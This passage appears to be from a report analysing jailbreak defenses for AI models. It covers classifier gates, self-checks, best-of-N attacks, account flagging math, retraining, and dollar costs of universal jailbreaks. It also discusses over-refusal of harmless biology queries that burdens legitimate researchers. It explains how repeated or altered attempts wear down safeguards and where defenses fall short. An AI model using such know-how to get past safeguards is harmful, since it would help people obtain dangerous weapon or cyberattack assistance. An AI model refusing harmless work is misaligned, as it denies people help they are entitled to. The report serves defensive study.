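The clearest improvement is in the added computing, which Anthropic puts at about 1% for one of its large models. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two rates come from different studies. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

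The one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is not the probability that a single attempt succeeds, because human testers wrote the attempts and could learn from their failures. A vulnerability also counted as high-risk only if the attack got the model to answer at least six of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

The final system's lower discovery rate could also be partly luck. If it were only as strong as the two-stage system without the probe, testers would have about a 50% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Even if it were only as strong as the separate classifiers, the chance would be about 12%.

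The design addresses an important weakness of layered defenses, which is that the gates may miss the same prompts. If two gates each miss 1% of harmful prompts independently, both miss only 1 in 10,000, but if they always miss the same prompts, the second gate adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less closely correlated with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run.

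Developers still often report protection as an average. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, July 2026) reported that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked a particular jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". As in the opening example, a 1% miss rate could mean that 100 attempts at each request succeed on 63% of requests or on only 1%.

A developer can lower the miss rate with a stricter threshold, but this also blocks more harmless prompts. Anthropic calls the extra blocked region a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Suppose a classifier's scores for altered copies of one request follow a bell curve, and 1% of the copies fall below the threshold and get through. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation would let through only about 0.04%. The chance that at least one of 100 copies gets through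 would fall from 63% to about 4%, but with 10,000 copies it would still be about 99%.

If the scores hardly changed with spelling, the same change could block every version of the request. A classifier that gives similar scores to prompts with the same meaning therefore needs a smaller safety margin. Anthropic has also worked on reducing disruption to harmless users. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut the number of biology queries that the system diverted to a less capable model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

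### Fixed and sampled verdicts

A filter that compares a score with a threshold normally gives the same verdict each time it checks the same prompt, so resending a rejected prompt doesn't help an attacker. A language model that samples its verdict at a temperature above zero may give different verdicts on the same prompt. If such a model wrongly accepts a prompt 5% of the time, an attacker who sends that prompt 100 times has a 99.4% chance of getting it accepted at least once.

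Taking several votes makes a sampled verdict more stable. Suppose an evaluator is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" to a harmful prompt. A single vote would let the prompt through half the time, but under Armstrong and colleagues' scoring rule, five votes would let it through 19% of the time and 25 votes about 5%. The attacker can still try again, but each try is less likely to work.

An attacker who changes the prompt gets a new decision from a safety classifier, even if the classifier stays the same. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested this with Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, protecting Llama 3.1 8B. One attack sent the same prompt 100 times for each request. The classifier passed every copy for ten requests, none for 86, and some for the other four. It passed 13.2% of all attempts, but only 14 of the 100 requests had any attempt pass.

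When the attacker instead sent 100 randomly altered copies of each request, the gate let through 2.6% of the copies, and 53 requests had at least one copy get through. If every copy had the same 2.6% chance, about 93 requests would have, so the gate's errors were still partly concentrated on certain requests. The model refused most of the copies that got through, so the attacker got harmful answers to 16 requests, compared with 13 when repeating fixed prompts.

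The same study compared Llama Guard with a self-check, in which an added instruction tells the model to assess the request before answering it, all in one response. With Gemma 2 9B as the protected model and 100 repetitions of a fixed prompt for each request, the results were:

| Defense | Attempts stopped | Harmful answers | Requests lost out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 99.8% | 23 | 12 |
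| Gate | 95.6% | 444 | 10 |

An attempt counts as stopped if the judge found no harmful answer, whether or not the defense blocked it. With the gate, 95.6% of attempts were stopped. The gate itself blocked 92.5%, and the model refused most of the other 3.1%. With the self-check, 99.8% were stopped, all through the model's responses, because the self-check has no separate blocking step.

The gate let through about 19 times as many harmful answers as the self-check, but they came from only 10 requests, an average of 44 each. The self-check's 23 harmful answers came from 12 requests, about two each. An attacker who needs one harmful answer to a request gains little from the other 43. The difference in the number of requests that got a harmful answer is too small to show which defense is better, though the average stopping rates would have suggested a large advantage for the self-check.

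To measure how much sampling a new verdict each time weakens the self-check, the researchers lowered the protected model's temperature from 1 to 0. They compared the self-check with a defense that asks a separate model, always at temperature 0, whether the request is harmful. The table shows how many of 100 requests were lost, again with repeated fixed prompts.

| Protected model | No defense, T = 1 → 0 | Self-check, T = 1 → 0 | Separate model, T = 1 → 0 |
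|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Lowering the temperature reduced successful attacks against the self-check by 44% to 100%, compared with 17% to 38% against the separate model and 12% to 24% without a defense. Much of the attacker's success against the self-check had therefore come from sampling its verdict repeatedly. On the 70B model, the difference between the two defenses could be due to chance.

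*Depth, Not Breadth* recommends screening requests in a separate call that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. This prevents an attacker from getting a different verdict by resending the prompt, but it doesn't make the verdict more accurate. At temperature 1, the self-check let through fewer harmful requests than the separate model did on Gemma and Qwen. The researchers didn't measure how many harmless requests each defense would refuse, or how much time and computing a separate call would add.

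How well the self-check works depends heavily on the model it protects. Llama 3.1 8B often made the assessment it was asked for but then didn't refuse, while Gemma and Qwen refused about 97% of the time. Rewording the instruction weakened the self-check in all eight tests, although the researchers had expected their changes to strengthen it.

The self-check did very well against the original form of best-of-N jailbreaking, which randomly changes letters and capitals. After 100 attempts per request, the attack had succeeded on between zero and three of 100 requests on each of the four models. On Llama 3.1 8B, where it succeeded on three requests, 0.03% of attempts worked. If every request had that success rate, 10,000 attempts per request would succeed on about 95% of requests, so the result doesn't show that the self-check would withstand a much longer attack. The gate and the self-check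 had different weaknesses, which is a reason to combine them, but the researchers didn't test the combination.

A model can also assess a conversation for misuse after answering. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic has Claude do this after each response. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. The assessment comes too late to withhold the answer, but it can alert the provider to an attacker who is still trying.

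## Defenses that act on the series of attempts

A best-of-N attack usually fails many times before it succeeds, and the provider of a hosted model receives every failed request. A thousand altered copies of one request are far more suspicious together than any one is alone. The success rates from 2024 come from uninterrupted attacks, so they don't show how far an attacker would get against a provider that acts on the pattern of repeated requests.

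### Limits, flags and suspension

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given period. By itself, it slows the attack without making each attempt less likely to work. At 100 requests a day, 10,000 attempts take 100 days. The extra time helps if the provider uses it to review the account or improve its classifiers. Strict limits are also hard to apply to business customers, because a company that builds a product on the model may send thousands of requests an hour for its users.

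A provider can also count how many times a classifier has flagged an account's requests, or the answers to them, as suspicious. One flag may be too weak a reason to act, but twenty in an hour are hard to explain innocently, and the provider can then restrict or suspend the account. The provider can also check whether the same harmful request is arriving from several accounts, which per-account counts would miss.

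These measures can work with a fairly weak classifier, because a flagging system only has to detect one of the failed attempts that come before a successful one. A filter that blocks individual attempts has to catch the one that would succeed, which may be the one in a thousand that it misclassifies.

### The chance of success before a flag

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the provider independently flags each attempt with probability d, and the provider closes the account at the first flag. A success counts even if the provider flags that attempt, because the attacker already has the answer.

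An attempt can succeed, with probability p, or fail and draw a flag, with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The series therefore ends in success with probability

p / [p + (1 − p)d] = p / (p + d − pd)

For p = 0.001 and d = 0.05, this is 0.001/0.05095, or about 2%. The series lasts about 20 attempts on average. Without flags, the same attacker would have a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts and could keep going after that.

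| Success per attempt (p) | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

The formula does not depend on N, the number of attempts. When p is much smaller than d, the attacker's chance of eventual success is roughly p/d, so refusal training that makes p ten times smaller also makes that chance about ten times smaller. Without flags, the same training would only make the attack take ten times as long.

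However, suspending accounts at the first flag would shut out too many honest users. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, a person who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of losing the account. The provider can wait for several flags instead. If r is the attacker's chance of success before the first flag, the chance of success before the k-th flag is 1 − (1 − r)^k, because after each flagged failure the attacker again has chance r of succeeding before the next flag. The next table uses r = 2% and the same honest user.

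| Flags that end the account | Attacker succeeds first | Honest user loses the account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 3 | 6% | 8% |
| 10 | 18% | about 1 in 10 million |

Assuming that d, the chance that an attempt is flagged, is the same for every request causes the largest error. Suppose the classifier flags 10% of attempts at half of all harmful requests and never flags attempts at the other half. The average d is still 5%, but an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed on every request in the second half, so the overall chance of success is about 50% instead of the 2% expected with a uniform d.

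The model also understates the attacker's chances because it treats suspension as immediate. If the attacker can make another 100 attempts before the provider acts on the first flag, their chance of success rises from 2% to about 11%. Having more than one account raises the chance further, so providers need to review activity across accounts.

Other assumptions overstate the attacker's success. A provider that has seen 50 near-copies of a request should find the next one more suspicious, so d should rise during the series. Many attackers would also give up long before a flag stopped them. Differences in p between requests shape the curve of success against N, but they matter little here because the chance of success is nearly proportional to p when p is far below d. Withholding flagged answers also makes little difference, lowering the chance of success from 1.96% to 1.87%.

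*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, provides some evidence on d. The researchers sent dangerous requests in plain wording to four commercial models and recorded how often the provider's system blocked them before the model answered. Anthropic's system for Claude Fable 5 blocked all of them. OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked 81% to 94% of the requests about cyberattacks, depending on the test set, but less than 3% of those about chemical weapons. If a provider counted only these blocks as flags, d would vary greatly by subject, as in the example that raised the attacker's chance to 50%. A provider could also count the model's own refusals as flags, and altered requests may be blocked more or less often than plain ones.

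### Retraining on observed attacks

A provider that notices an attack can use it as training data. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took only one successful jailbreak from each of six attack strategies and had a language model write about 1,000 variations on each. Retraining an input classifier on these variations cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% on average across three models of the time. The reduction was 93.6% for modified versions of the attacks, some of which added misspellings and random characters. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

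Much of the reduction in successful attacks came from the variations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, the average success rate over both kinds of test was 12%. With the variations, it was about 1.3%. If every request had that chance of success on each attempt, 100 attempts would still succeed on 73% of requests.

None of the six strategies was best-of-N jailbreaking. Hughes and colleagues found no pattern that separated successful augmentations from failed ones, so a classifier that learned only particular spellings would probably miss the next successful prompt. A classifier that learned to recognize what oddly written requests mean might do better. The provider would at least have plenty of training examples, since an attacker may send hundreds of failed versions of a request before one works.

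Peng and colleagues also say that rapid retraining is a reasonable defense only when the provider can detect the attack and update the system quickly, and when a single failure would not be catastrophic. These conditions are hard to meet against best-of-N jailbreaking, because the attempts can run in parallel and finish within hours. If the attack succeeds before the provider retrains the system, retraining protects only against later attackers.

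### Models that anyone can download

None of these defenses protects a model whose weights are public. When people run a copy on their own hardware, the developer never sees their requests, so it can't limit the number of attempts or learn from the failures, and it has no account to suspend. It can retrain the next version, but that doesn't change the copies already downloaded. Those copies have only the safeguards built into the model itself, which users can remove by retraining it.

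Developers don't always fix known weaknesses in the next version either. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and found that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor still worked unchanged. Low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every dangerous subject tested, so an attacker would rarely need a second attempt.

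### What providers disclose

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 shows that at least one provider reviews how people use its models over time. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic found and blocked, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that the users included state-backed research groups. These cases are evidence that review catches some serious cases, but they don't show how many Anthropic missed, so we can't use them to estimate d.

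In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues needed 5,179 attempts before GPT-4.1 began to reproduce a Harry Potter book, and no account limit stopped them first. Requests for a novel may draw less attention than requests for weapon instructions, so this is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to repeated attempts at the more dangerous request.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, seldom show how risk grows with repeated attempts. In a 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one test and for 1 and 200 attempts on others. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and neither Google nor Meta reported how results changed with the number of attempts.

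These figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. The table gives Anthropic's results for two earlier models, as reported by The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*) and VentureBeat.

| Model and setting | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
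| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | | | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | | | | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding, no added safeguards | | | | 0% |

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time within 100, so the one-attempt figure alone understates the risk from repeated attempts. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rate after 100 attempts would have been 99%. The lower measured rate suggests that some of the test cases were much harder to attack than others, just as some harmful requests are.

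Suspending accounts is also less useful against prompt injection than against jailbreaks. In prompt injection, the account belongs to the person whose assistant reads the hidden instructions, so suspending it would punish the victim.

Most available figures for the newest models give the success rate of a single attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, reports the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

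| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are varied attacks designed to get past safeguards, so the rates for random spelling changes could be quite different. The figures also don't show how much repeated attempts help. An average success rate of 1.4% per attempt is compatible with 100 independent attempts succeeding on anywhere from 1.4% to 76% of requests.

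A public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026 shows that the share of attackers who succeed can differ greatly from the share of attempts that do. About 4,500 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages on average, but only about a quarter of them ever succeeded. Some probably sent only a few messages, but skill and the choice of model must have mattered too, since the break rate per message ranged from 0.3% on the hardest model to 11.4% on the easiest.

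### The burden on honest users and researchers

A provider that counts flags over weeks has to keep some record of what people asked. Review across accounts intrudes more on privacy, because it compares the conversations of unrelated users, nearly all of them honest. Storing only the flags would protect privacy better than storing the conversations, but it would leave a wrongly suspended user with little evidence for an appeal.

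Ordinary users also repeat prompts. They ask again when an answer is poor, and software developers send the same prompt hundreds of times to test a product. Flagging repetition alone would catch many of these users, so a flagging system has to consider the content as well.

Judging requests by content puts the burden of false flags on people in particular professions. The honest user in the earlier table had a 0.1% chance of a false flag on each request, but a toxicologist might face a 5% chance and would reach ten flags after about 200 requests. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows how much legitimate work current safeguards already affect. It repeatedly sent models a fixed set of biology prompts, and one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless ones in October 2026, then about 57% in early November. The change helped biologists, but it also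 means that a safeguard measured at a model's release may not be the one in force a few months later.

Safety researchers are the hardest group to tell apart from attackers, because they send the same requests. Suspending them can also deprive the provider of examples it needs for retraining. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies, although companies can usually fix the ones they know about. Approved research accounts would help with both problems if independent researchers could get them.

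### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison measured security in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The requests were for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

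The researchers called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one subject. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per subject and dropped any that worked on fewer than four.

| Model | Universal attacks, 1,000 random | Universal attacks, 500 expert | Average cost, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
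| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The comparison covers far more than best-of-N jailbreaking but leaves out attacks that repeatedly query a model and adapt to its answers. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head described the comparison as deliberately not the hardest possible test.

In the part of the study that bears directly on repeated attempts, the researchers sent each of 360 requests ten times in plain wording, with no jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. Plain repetition therefore achieved very little on three of the four models, at least over ten tries.

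The average costs are total spending divided by the number of universal attacks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding and confirming the first. Depending on the subject, this was $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, except in biology, where random search found no universal attack on either model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every subject, but the full study found no universal attack in biology on that model even with expert help.

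The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound. A test of 1,000 random combinations found none that worked. It would very probably have found one if more than about three in every 1,000 worked, so the true rate is very probably lower than that and could be zero. Testing twice as many combinations without success would double the bound, even if the model stayed the same. The bound also assumes that the attacker uses FAR.AI's toolkit and picks combinations at random.

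Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. The standard covers only attacks that other developers' defenses already withstand, so failing it is informative, but passing it doesn't certify a model as secure. The recommended defenses include monitoring a model's reasoning and internal states and adding independent filters, but none involves limiting or suspending accounts.

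FAR.AI planned to add models as companies released them. On November 11, 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still described only the four models from July.

### What a cost adds to a success rate

Once every model eventually fails, success rates no longer help to compare them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing models in collaboration with their developers, Davies reports that his team had broken every leading model it tested, but that doing so had become much harder. To show that improvement, an evaluation has to measure how much effort an attack takes, not only whether it eventually works.

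The cost that Timm and colleagues estimate is roughly the price of an attempt, multiplied by the number of attempts needed to test one attack and by the number of attacks tried before one works. Suppose an attempt costs five cents and one attack in 100 is universal. The attacker tests every attack on eight requests, then tests the 5% that look promising on 95 more, for an average of 12.75 attempts per attack. Finding a universal attack then takes about 1,275 attempts and costs about $64.

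Unlike a success rate, this figure includes the work of finding an attack and checking that it is reliable. It also distinguishes a lucky answer from a reusable method. Random augmentation was cheap in 2024, but most of the prompts it found failed on a second try. An attacker using that method has to pay for a new search for each request, while someone who buys a universal jailbreak can use it for many.

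The dollar figure has its own weaknesses. If a company halves its prices, breaking its model costs half as much, even though the safeguards are unchanged. The cost also depends on the attacker's skill. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones, so a skilled attacker would spend far less on attempts.

The estimate also counts only the fees for using the model. In the $64 example, a provider that flagged 5% of attempts would have raised about 64 flags before the search ended, and a rule that suspended accounts after ten flags would probably have stopped it early. Including lost accounts and the risk of exposure could make the estimate much higher for a provider that acts on flags, but not for one that ignores them. FAR.AI's ranking therefore compares the safeguards on individual requests and leaves out the defenses that should matter most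 against a long series of attempts.

When no attack succeeds, an estimate of the cost of breaking a defense, like any other measure, applies only to the kinds of attack tried. After an AI assistant withstood 6,000 prompt-injection attempts, Willison (2026) warned that this was no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures suggest that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is below about 0.05% for attempts of the same kind, but they put no limit on p for a better attack.

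A jailbreak's cost and success rate don't measure how much damage its answers could do. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant but did not directly test whether they were accurate. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a rating that would better account for potential damage. It grades a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use, much as security teams already score flaws in ordinary software. A $58 jailbreak that yields only textbook chemistry could then rank below a $10,000 one that yields a working weapon design.
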